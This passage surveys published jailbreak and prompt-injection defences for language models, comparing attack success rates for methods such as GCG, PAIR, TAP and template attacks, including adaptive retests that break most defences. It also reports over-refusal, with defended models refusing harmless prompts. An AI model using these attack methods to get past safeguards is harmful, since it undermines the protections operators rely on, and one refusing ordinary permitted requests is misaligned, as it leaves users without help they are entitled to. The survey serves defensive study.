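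Removing the examples raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 3.6% to 10.8%, and removing the written analysis raised it to 10.5%. Both rates are still well below the self-reminder's, so stating the priority probably helps too. Four hand-written prompts designed to reverse the priority raised the rate to 7.8%, but this test has the same weakness as Xie and colleagues' test, because nobody optimised the prompts.

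The longer instructions made small models less useful. Vicuna-7B's win rate against an older OpenAI model on 80 harmless questions fell from 72.5% to 50.0%, though GPT-4's win rate on another set of 100 did not change. The self-reminder also lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on that second set from 88% to 75%. Shorter answers may explain part of these drops, because the GPT-4 judge could have preferred longer ones.

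### Optimising the defensive text with gradients

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (2024) turns GCG's approach round. The defender adds a suffix to every prompt and uses gradients to choose tokens that make a safe answer more likely. In outline, the goal is

$$\min_{s}\ \max_{A}\ -\log p\big(\text{safe answer} \mid A(x), s\big)$$

where $x$ is a harmful request, $A$ a jailbreak applied to it and $s$ the defensive suffix. The search alternates between two steps. It first applies the jailbreak that does best against the current suffix, then changes tokens in the suffix to restore the refusal. The result can only be as general as the jailbreaks that the search tries, and later tests suggest that this is a serious limit.

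### Later tests, and harmless prompts refused

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran all four defences on Vicuna-7B. They list "random search" separately from Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, which adds a template.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random search | Template and random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 74% | 67% | 72% |
| Self-reminder | 3% | 42% | 61% | 63% |
| Refusal examples | 2% | 34% | 24% | 23% |
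| Goal prioritisation | 18% | 44% | 22% | 59% |
| Gradient-optimised suffix | 19% | 42% | 57% | 61% |

The self-reminder stopped nearly all GCG attacks but had little effect on random search. The undefended figures are averages over 19 judges that disagreed widely, so drops of six or nine points are too small to show protection. The large differences are harder to dismiss, and they indicate that refusal examples worked much better than the self-reminder on this model.

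Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found the reverse ranking. They tried nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B with 50 AdvBench requests. They measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses in full or in part, using 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark made for this purpose.

| Defence | Average of nine attacks | PAIR | AutoDAN (genetic) | Over-refusal, Llama-3.1-8B | Over-refusal, Qwen3.5-4B |
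|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 22% | 76% | 8.0% | 2.4% |
| Self-reminder | 6.4% | 6% | 20% | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Refusal examples | 20.2% | 20% | 66% | 7.2% | 7.6% |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.2% | 8% | 10% | 17.6% | 7.2% |
| Gradient-optimised suffix | 10.0% | 2% | 64% | 57.2% | 16.0% |

In this test, the self-reminder worked about as well as goal prioritisation, and refusal examples prevented only one of PAIR's 11 successes. GCG never worked on the undefended model, so the test doesn't show how well the defences stop GCG's suffixes. The gradient-optimised defensive suffix did best against PAIR, but it didn't stop most of AutoDAN's successes and made Llama refuse more than half of the harmless prompts.

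The reminder also impaired normal use much more than the 2023 language tests had indicated. Llama refused 55 of the 250 harmless prompts with the reminder and 20 without it. Qwen3.5-4B refused 12 instead of 6, and Mia and colleagues found that Qwen's answers to harmless prompts became more helpful on average. XSTest prompts are deliberately borderline, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals than these rates imply. An operator would still need to measure over-refusal on their own model, because the same reminder raised Llama's refusal rate by 14 percentage points and Qwen's by about two.

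## Asking a model to check the answer

An operator can also let the model answer, then use another model call to decide whether the user should see the result. *LLM Self Defense* (Phute, Helbling and colleagues, 2023) proposed a simple version. A program puts the answer into a fixed yes-or-no prompt about whether the text is harmful, and blocks the answer if the checking model outputs yes. The checking model can be a second instance of the same model and needs no extra training.

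The checker isn't given the user's message, so a GCG suffix or a PAIR story normally doesn't reach it. Answers are also harder to disguise than requests, because an attacker has little use for an answer without the harmful content. The checker isn't asked to help a user either, so the conflict between helpfulness and safety that many jailbreaks exploit doesn't arise.

The drawback is that an answer can be ambiguous without its question. "Yes, mix them in equal parts" could be about salad dressing or something dangerous.

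If the target complies with probability $p$ and the checker misses a share $m$ of harmful answers, a harmful answer reaches the user with probability

$$p \cdot m$$

For example, if a checker screens the target's answers and misses 2% of the harmful ones, an attack that works on the target half the time would succeed 1% of the time.

### The original test

Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from GPT-3.5 and the same number from Llama-2-7B. They obtained the harmful answers by hand, giving GPT-3.5 requests with a fictional or well-meaning framing and giving Llama-2 the opening of a compliant answer to continue. Each model then judged both sets, with the question of whether the text was harmful placed either before or after it.

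| Checker | Source of answers | Accuracy, question first | Accuracy, question last | False positives, question first | False positives, question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 98% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2 | Llama-2 | 77% | 94.6% | 42% | 9% |
| Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 81.8% | 80% | 38% |

Both models caught at least 96% of the harmful answers whether the question came before or after the answer, so its position mainly affected false positives. With the question first, Llama-2 even flagged instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think that asking first made it overcautious. With the question last, Llama-2 still flagged 38% of GPT-3.5's harmless answers, which is far too many for ordinary use.

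The paper says the defence cuts attack success to "virtually 0", but the evidence is thin. GPT-3.5 flagged 49 of the 50 harmful answers it had generated, so its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The researchers also hand-picked explicitly harmful answers from Llama-2, which are probably the easiest to recognise. They tried to include GCG, but their search did not converge, so the test contains no answers produced by an optimised suffix.

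### Testing the check against GCG and PAIR

*SafeDecoding* (2024) tested the same idea against automatic attacks, as a comparison for a defence of its own. It counted success by phrase matching.

| Attack | Vicuna, no defence | Vicuna, answer checked | Llama-2, no defence | Llama-2, answer checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 12% | 32% | 12% |
| PAIR | 88% | 12% | 18% | 0% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 88% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
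| DeepInception | 100% | 88% | 10% | 2% |

The check stopped most attacks on Vicuna, but GCG and PAIR each still succeeded on about one request in eight. It hardly affected DeepInception, which asks for a story within a story. Phrase matching doesn't measure harm, so some of these stories may have been fairly mild, but GPT-4 still rated their average harm at 3.0 out of 5 with the check, down from 3.6 without it.

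False positives were a much bigger problem on Llama-2 than on Vicuna. On MT-Bench, a test of ordinary instructions scored from 1 to 10, the check lowered Vicuna's score from 6.70 to 6.48 and Llama-2's from 6.38 to 1.31. If a stock refusal scores 1, the check must have blocked about 94% of Llama-2's answers. Phute and colleagues had measured a false-positive rate of 9% when Llama-2 judged its own answers, so its verdicts evidently depend a lot on the set-up.

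Some later methods check an answer without asking the model to judge it. PARDEN, for example, has the model repeat its answer and treats a mismatch between the two versions as a sign of a jailbreak, according to *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024).

### Reading the request, the answer or both

Brown, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs*, tested whether a checker still works when it sees the attack. They gave the checker the request, the answer or both, using 100 AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes. Without a defence, the suffixes succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna-7B. With Vicuna as its own checker, the success rate fell to 0% when the checker read only the request or only the answer, and to 3% when it read both.

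Hiding the suffix was therefore unnecessary in this test. Brown and colleagues conclude that a suffix can make a model write harmful text without impairing its ability to recognise a harmful request. This is plausible because GCG optimises the suffix to make the model begin its reply by complying, not to change how it classifies text.

But the checkers also reacted to the suffix itself. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write 100 harmless requests, and the four general-purpose checkers (Vicuna, Llama-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4) flagged at most 2% of them. With a GCG suffix added, GPT-4 flagged 68% and the other three flagged all of them. A checker that reads the request may therefore block a GCG attack because the suffix looks strange. Reacting to strange suffixes wouldn't help against PAIR, and the study tested only suffix attacks.

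Commercial moderation services did much worse at checking Vicuna's answers. GCG's success rate was still 86% with OpenAI's service, 60% with Perspective API and 56% with Microsoft Azure's.

Brown and colleagues also report that GCG succeeded 83% of the time against a model protected by Llama Guard 2, a filter trained by Meta, when the filter read both the request and the answer. This conflicts with their appendix, which gives the filter an F1 score of 83.6% for the same combination. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so a score that high requires the filter to have caught at least 72% of the harmful cases. At most 28% of the attacks could then have succeeded, so the 83% is probably a mistake.

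The checker is itself a language model, so an attacker can target it too. In these tests, attacks that also targeted the checker succeeded more often, but never as often as attacks on an undefended model.

### Checking the request while the model answers

A model can't check a whole answer until the target has finished writing it. Suppose an answer takes ten seconds to write and one second to check. If the operator holds back all the text until the check is done, the user waits 11 seconds to see anything, whereas most chatbots show the first words almost immediately.

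*SelfDefend* (Wang, Wu et al., 2024) avoids most of this wait by checking the request instead of the answer. It sends the request to the target model and a checker at the same time, and holds back the target's text until the checker finishes. For a harmless request, the checker outputs only the word "No", which usually arrives quickly. In the example above, the user would wait about one second and then see the answer appear as usual.

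Wang and colleagues tried two instructions for the checker. The direct version asks it to quote any part of the request that breaks the rules, while the intent version asks it to summarise what the user really wants and then judge the summary. In each test, the same model was both target and checker. They also used phrase matching, so the last column shows how many of 805 ordinary prompts still received an answer.

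| Set-up | GCG | PAIR | TAP | Ordinary prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 56% | 72% | 67% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5, direct check | 45% | 60% | 61% | 95.7% |
| GPT-3.5, intent check | 19% | 29% | 2% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4 alone | 8% | 33% | 31% | 97.3% |
| GPT-4, direct check | 0% | 10% | 8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4, intent check | 5% | 18% | 17% | 97.0% |

GPT-3.5 answered two thirds of the TAP prompts, but it classified nearly all of them as harmful when it had to summarise their purpose first. Asking directly, without the summary, worked well only with GPT-4, the more capable model.

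At least 95% of ordinary prompts had no extra delay in three of the four combinations of model and instruction. In the fourth, GPT-3.5 with the intent check, the share was about 80%. The operator still pays for a second model call on every prompt, and for any text the target writes before the checker blocks a request.

A checker that sees only the request must also recognise a harmful request when it is disguised. DrAttack splits a request into innocent-looking pieces, and the intent check reduced its success rate against GPT-3.5 only from 78% to 71%. With GPT-4, the direct check reduced it from 74% to 4%.

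### Trained filters

A smaller model trained for the task can check answers with less compute. The best-known example is Llama Guard (2023), which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B. It labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe and names the category of harm. When judging an answer, it also reads the request.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model for SelfDefend on GPT-4's verdicts for about 39,000 prompts. They compared their filters with Meta's on attacks built for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the share of prompts that each filter let through when it read only the request.

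| Filter | GCG | Random search | PAIR | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 40% | 41% | 46% | 99% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 17% | 53% | 41% | 99% |
| SelfDefend, direct | 6% | 6% | 25% | 97% |
| SelfDefend, intent | 11% | 2% | 24% | 99% |

The SelfDefend filters did better on all three attacks, with almost no loss on ordinary prompts. PAIR got past them most often, as it had with most of the simpler defences. The tuned filters added an average delay of at most about 0.01 seconds on ordinary prompts.

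Several members of the same team later worked on *Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which compared running three filters on the request alone with running them on the request and answer together. The target was Llama 3 8B, and an attack counted as successful only if GPT-4o gave the answer the highest harm score. Without a filter, the study's seven single-turn attacks, which included GCG and TAP, succeeded 14.2% of the time on average.

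| Filter | Reads the request only | Reads the request and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 13.1% | 12.0% |
| WildGuard | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner, which reasons in writing first | 2.1% | 3.1% |

The choice of filter mattered far more than where it was placed. The original Llama Guard stopped very little, while the two newer filters stopped most attacks in either position. The newer filters did slightly better when given only the request, which is unexpected if answers are easier to judge. One likely reason is that a filter given only the request blocks anything that sounds dangerous.

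All three filters also had markedly fewer false positives when they read the answer as well as the request. On a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the request, but less than 5% when it also read the answer. The answer can show that an alarming question had a harmless purpose, or that the target model has already refused. However, the user has to wait until the answer is finished.

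### Llama Guard 3 against three kinds of suffix

A check of the answer judges its content, so it should work about equally well however the attacker obtained that content. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025) tested this with three suffix attacks on 13 open models, using the 520 AdvBench requests. One attack used random suffixes, another used GCG, and the third was their own method, which builds suffixes from tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. All the suffixes ended with a short compliant opening. Each attack had eight suffixes per request, and a request counted as broken if any of the eight worked.

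| Attack | No filter | Perplexity filter on the prompt | Llama Guard 3 on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random suffixes | 54.4% | 52.7% | 6.1% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% | 8.5% |
| Li and Liu's method | 76.9% | 76.0% | 17.5% |

The perplexity filter stopped nearly all the GCG attacks but almost none of the others. Llama Guard 3 greatly reduced the success rates of all three attacks, blocking between 52% and 56% of answers for each. Together, the filters kept GCG's success rate at 1.0% or less but made hardly any further difference to Li and Liu's method, which still succeeded on about 17% of requests.

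The filter worked better than these results suggest, because eight suffixes give the attacker eight chances to get past it. But its effect differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. On Qwen2.5-72B, one of the most resistant targets, Llama Guard 3 lowered the success rate of Li and Liu's method only from 37.9% to 30.4%. An operator can't assume that a filter will work as well on a particular model as it does on average. The attacks were also static, since Li and Liu did not design their suffixes to get past Llama Guard 3.

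### Using both checks

An operator can check the request first and then the answer, which catches some attacks that either check alone would miss. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) does this with two language-model agents. In one of its tests, the request check detected 85.6% of attacks, and adding the answer check raised this to 87.8%, so the answer check caught about 15% of the attacks that the request check had missed. This may understate its value, because the target model could have refused some of the remaining attacks, leaving no harmful answer to detect.

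These checks were much slower than the small filters. The request check took 6.8 seconds on average and the answer check 3.6 seconds, mostly because they waited for outside model services. The request check used about 8,500 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens each time, which would be expensive for a service whose users mostly ask short, harmless questions.

Checking the final answer also offers less protection when the model can act as well as write. Mia and colleagues found that an agent's plans, stored memory and use of tools could remain unsafe even when a defence successfully filtered its final response. An operator of such an agent would have to check each action before it happens, which adds time and computation at every step.

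## Testing defences with attacks designed against them

Most published tests of the early defences used static attacks, which are not adapted to the defence being tested. Researchers had learned to distrust such tests years earlier, while studying attacks that change an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences published at leading conferences kept failing against small variations on known attacks.

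Jain and colleagues describe one way a weak image defence could look strong. Some defences cleaned up each image before classifying it, which often stalled the attacker's optimiser. The attack then failed, but images that would fool the classifier still existed, and researchers found them once they modified the search. Carlini and colleagues had met the same problem with text in 2023, when their optimisers missed solutions known to exist.

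If $\mathrm{ASR}(A, D)$ is the success rate of attack $A$ against defence $D$, the figure that matters for security is the worst case, which is at least as high as the best result from the attacks already tried:

$$\max_{\text{all } A} \mathrm{ASR}(A, D) \;\ge\; \max_{A \,\in\, \text{tried}} \mathrm{ASR}(A, D)$$

If ten old attacks succeed between 0% and 4% of the time, the worst case is somewhere between 4% and 100%. But if one of the ten succeeds 60% of the time, no cleverer attack is needed to show that the defence is weak. Pratap and colleagues could therefore learn something by testing the six defences in their study against public jailbreaks that nobody had adapted to them. If a defence fails against those, there is no reason to expect it to do better against an attacker who has studied it.

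### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Adversarial training was the most successful defence for image classifiers. It attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to withstand what the attack finds. For a language model that should refuse a harmful request $x$, the goal is roughly

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}} -\log p_\theta\big(\text{refusal} \mid a(x)\big)\Big]$$

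where $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of changes that the training attack can make to the request. The model has no direct training on prompts outside $\mathcal{A}$.

*HarmBench* applied this method to Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, using GCG as the training attack. The resulting model, R2D2, resisted GCG better than any other model in the benchmark. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to R2D2, compared with 31.8% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 30.2% for Llama-2-13B-Chat. R2D2 also resisted every other attack better than the original Zephyr did, but the improvement was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP.

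Andriushchenko and colleagues then attacked R2D2. The first three rates in the table come from *HarmBench*, which used different requests and a different judge.

| Attack on R2D2 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GCG | 6% |
| PAIR | 48% |
| TAP | 61% |
| Standard template alone | 8% |
| Standard template, random search and self-transfer | 12% |
| Template with an example answer | 90% |
| Template with an example answer, and random search | 100% |

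With the standard template, random search and self-transfer raised the success rate only from 8% to 12%, a gain of two requests out of 50. Andriushchenko and colleagues reasoned that R2D2 had learned to refuse prompts structured as a request followed by an adversarial suffix, so they changed the structure. Their other template, which included an example of a harmful answer, worked on 90% of requests before any random search.

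The choice of template even changes which model looks safer. The standard template, with search and self-transfer, succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 12% of those to R2D2. The example template, with search, succeeded on 76% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 100% of those to R2D2.

R2D2's training usually stops an attacker who has only GCG, but resistance to the training attack was a poor predictor of resistance in general. *HarmBench* suggested training on several attacks at once. That would enlarge $\mathcal{A}$, though an attacker could still look for a prompt outside it.

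### Training on hand-written attacks

Jain and colleagues had tried a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training in 2023, and it failed. An attack on an image classifier may need only one to five gradient computations, so a developer can run it at every training step, but generating a single GCG suffix could take hours. The team therefore replaced optimised attacks with harmful prompts that people had written for an earlier study, and paired them with refusals.

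They mixed these prompts into the ordinary instructions used to fine-tune LLaMA-1-7B, an early Meta model. In the mixed runs, one example in five was a harmful prompt.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, no suffix | Harmful requests answered, GCG suffix | Score on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions only | 95% | 96% | 48.5% |
| Mixed from the start | 94% | 96% | 45.0% |
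| Ordinary first, then 500 mixed steps | 89% | 95% | 47.4% |

The model barely learned to refuse plain requests, so unsurprisingly it didn't resist suffixes. A harsher version of the training also taught the model to make the harmful example answers less likely, but it then repeated "cannot" or "harm" in response to most instructions. When the team reduced the share of harmful prompts to 10% and 5%, the model repeated a single token in response to almost every prompt.

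This was a weak trial of adversarial training because the training data included no optimised suffixes. R2D2 is the better test, and it shows that adversarial training can work against the attack used in training.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested twelve published defences in October 2025. They argued that researchers usually tested defences on fixed lists of old prompts, or with standard attacks such as GCG and TAP, run with little compute and not adapted to the defence.

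Their own attacks all follow the loop familiar from GCG and PAIR: propose some candidates, score them, keep the best and use them to propose more. They used four kinds of search:

- Gradient search was ordinary GCG. They ran it on only one defence because they consider gradient methods for text unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trained an attacker model that had no safety training of its own. It read the methods section of the paper describing the defence, made five attempts in each session with feedback after each one, and had 32 sessions per request. Training then made its more successful prompts more likely.
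- The program that their abstract calls random search was closer to a genetic algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote promising candidates, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the search stopped after at most 800 queries.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the twelve defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other ten protect against prompt injection. There are AgentDojo results for seven of those ten and for Meta SecAlign, a model with built-in protection. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office and travel tasks for AI agents.

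The table compares the success rates of AgentDojo's built-in static attack and the adaptive search. These AgentDojo figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in Meta SecAlign's row.

| Type | Defence | Threat | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Robust prompt optimisation | Jailbreaks | – | 98% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt sandwiching | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
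| Training | Circuit breakers | Jailbreaks | – | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | – | 100% |
| Training | Meta SecAlign | Prompt injection | 5% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Secret check | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | – | Over 80% |
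| Secret check | MELON | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

The original papers for most of the twelve defences reported attack success rates near zero. Meta SecAlign, for example, reported 2%, and Data Sentinel reported almost no missed attacks. Data Sentinel's figure in the table is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defence.

The attacker model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on nearly every HarmBench request against both jailbreak defences. Against robust prompt optimisation, which adds a defensive suffix chosen with gradients, it succeeded 98% of the time and GCG 96%. In Mia and colleagues' 2026 test on Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR got past the same kind of suffix on only 2% of requests. Against circuit breakers, Geisler and colleagues had raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23% by giving it a better objective, and the attacker model reached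 100%. These tests differ in several ways, but the gaps between their success rates are too large for a cautious reader to trust the low figures.

Attacks that optimise a score can also raise it without defeating the defence. In one test, the attacker model did this by repeating a string many times. Nasr and colleagues say they checked all the successful attacks by hand for this reason.

The results on GPT-5 Mini show how little a static test can reveal. AgentDojo's built-in attack never worked on this model, with or without a defence, so any defence tested that way would have looked perfect. The adaptive search succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defence and on 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence. The lowest rate was for Spotlighting, which marks off part of the text so that the model can tell the user's task from other material. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences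 add no robustness, but a fall from 75% to 47% on about 80 tasks is hard to explain by the choice of tasks. The fall could still be due to chance in the search, whose results varied a lot from run to run. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger search budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

The filters also made the model less useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks without a defence but only 39% with Protect AI or PIGuard. It completed 72% with PromptGuard, which stopped very few attacks.

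On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search program attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the program had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

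### The early defences side by side

Robust prompt optimisation was the only early jailbreak defence among the twelve defences tested. Perplexity filters, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check, self-reminders and checks of the model's answer have had no comparable retest. The broadest side-by-side comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who ran 19 attacks against 29 defences on Vicuna-7B in 2025. They used the same attacks throughout, so their results are best read as tests against static attacks.

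| Defence | GCG | PAIR | Random search | Template and random search | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 74% | 67% | 72% | 68% |
| Perplexity filter | 3% | 53% | 25% | 63% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 39% | 45% | 39% | 39% |
| SmoothLLM | 8% | 37% | 26% | 20% | 23% |
| Erase-and-check | 2% | 24% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| Self-reminder | 3% | 42% | 61% | 63% | 42% |
| Model checks the answer | 13% | 28% | 30% | 69% | 35% |

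Every defence except paraphrasing stopped most GCG attacks, but no defence did well against all four attack methods. Erase-and-check was the best defence against GCG and PAIR but the worst against random search, possibly because the random search suffixes were too long for it to erase completely.

SmoothLLM has the best average, but it also does some of the worst damage to ordinary answers. The template with random search had a 20% success rate against it, which is hard to reconcile with JailbreakBench, where the same attack succeeded on 68% of requests to a Vicuna-13B defended by SmoothLLM. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), like Chen and colleagues, ranks SmoothLLM above a perplexity filter against PAIR. Across four models, PAIR succeeded on an average of 21% of requests with SmoothLLM and 36% with the filter.

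Tests on newer models haven't settled how the defences rank. Pratap and colleagues measured five single-turn defences on six models, and the best defence lowered the average success rate of readable jailbreaks only from 13.3% to 10.7%. In 11 of the 30 pairings of defence and model, the jailbreaks succeeded more often with the defence than without it.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports a much better result for self-reminders. With the reminder, attacks on Mistral-7B succeeded 10% of the time, down from 50%, and attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 5% of the time, down from 45%. Paraphrasing worked equally well on Llama but not at all on Mistral. The evaluation used only 20 prompts per model, and its phrase-matching judge missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. Llama-3.1-8B wrote many of those, so some of the responses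 counted in the 45% may have been refusals.

All these tests were static. Ji and colleagues came closest to an adaptive comparison by running PAIR directly against each defended model. It still succeeded on 48% of requests with SmoothLLM and 28% with erase-and-check. PAIR was not designed to defeat either defence, so a search like Nasr and colleagues' would probably succeed more often.

### The case for raising the attacker's cost

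Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that tests of language model defences should limit the number of model evaluations an attacker can use. The standard borrowed from image classifiers limited how much an attack could change the picture, but a jailbreak doesn't need to look innocent to a person. GCG took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images, and the search behind their own tests used 513,000 model evaluations, so a defence that multiplied this work could make an attack impractical.

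Jain and colleagues also objected to assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence. Companies keep model weights and filters secret, and systems such as Apple's Face ID get much of their security from this secrecy. An attacker who does have a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning and doesn't need a jailbreak. Image researchers had failed for a decade to achieve complete robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the defence, and Jain and colleagues thought that insisting on it would lead people to dismiss defences useful in practice.

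They didn't predict how long the advantage would last, writing that the weakness of text optimisers might or might not change rapidly. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient search slow and unreliable. But attackers didn't have to wait for a better optimiser, because a language model can write the prompts. PAIR, which works this way, broke Vicuna for about 3 cents a request. In the AgentDojo tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive search needed a median of 13 queries for its first success with no defence, and between 14 and 46 with one, depending on the defence. Those medians leave out the tasks on which the search failed, but even PIGuard, which took the most queries to beat, raised the median less than fourfold.

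Keeping a defence secret helped somewhat. MELON runs the model a second time on a hidden dummy task and compares the two runs. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Attackers testing the filters saw each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. A company can withhold the score and suspend accounts that keep setting off the filter, so these filters might be harder to beat in practice than they were in the retest.

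In the human competition, MELON also seems to have made success much rarer. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode, 11.1% of submissions worked without it and 0.4% with it. On several models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard or Protect AI than without them. These rates are rough because the scoring rewarded short prompts, which encouraged people to resubmit variations of a prompt that already worked.

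Nasr and colleagues reject the amount of computation needed to break a defence as a measure of whether it is sound. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours is not secure in the sense that cryptography is. The disagreement over this measure is more about what a defence should achieve than about the evidence. A company that wants to discourage casual misuse can gain from a defence that takes a day to break, but it can't rely on that defence against a well-funded group.

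### How long jailbreaks take on leading models

The best evidence that jailbreaking can be made harder comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, its researcher Xander Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while the later one took more than seven hours. At the time of the talk, the team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

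These times are for universal jailbreaks, which work reliably over the many exchanges that a complicated harmful project would need. The team used whatever techniques worked, so the times don't measure GCG, PAIR or random search. Davies calls time a rough measure, and the times depend on the skill of people who had been doing this for two years.

Protection also varied between types of request and between models. Jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests for help with biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across the newest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers that monitor the conversation and extra training for robustness. In a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI, more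 capable models resisted attacks somewhat better, but the effect was small compared with the 40-fold change.

So Jain and colleagues' argument has held up better than the defences they tested. Seven hours of expert work will deter most people who are merely curious. But an attacker has to find a universal jailbreak only once. If the search takes seven hours and the jailbreak then works on 500 questions, the search time averages about 50 seconds per question. A GCG suffix that fits a single request needs another full search for every new one. A company can shorten the useful life of a universal jailbreak by finding and blocking it, which is partly why the institute reports its attacks to developers.

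Davies saw much less progress on open-weight models, where an attacker can remove the safeguards directly. On closed models, he expected attacks to keep growing more complex, because each improvement in the defences had led his team to build a more sophisticated attack.
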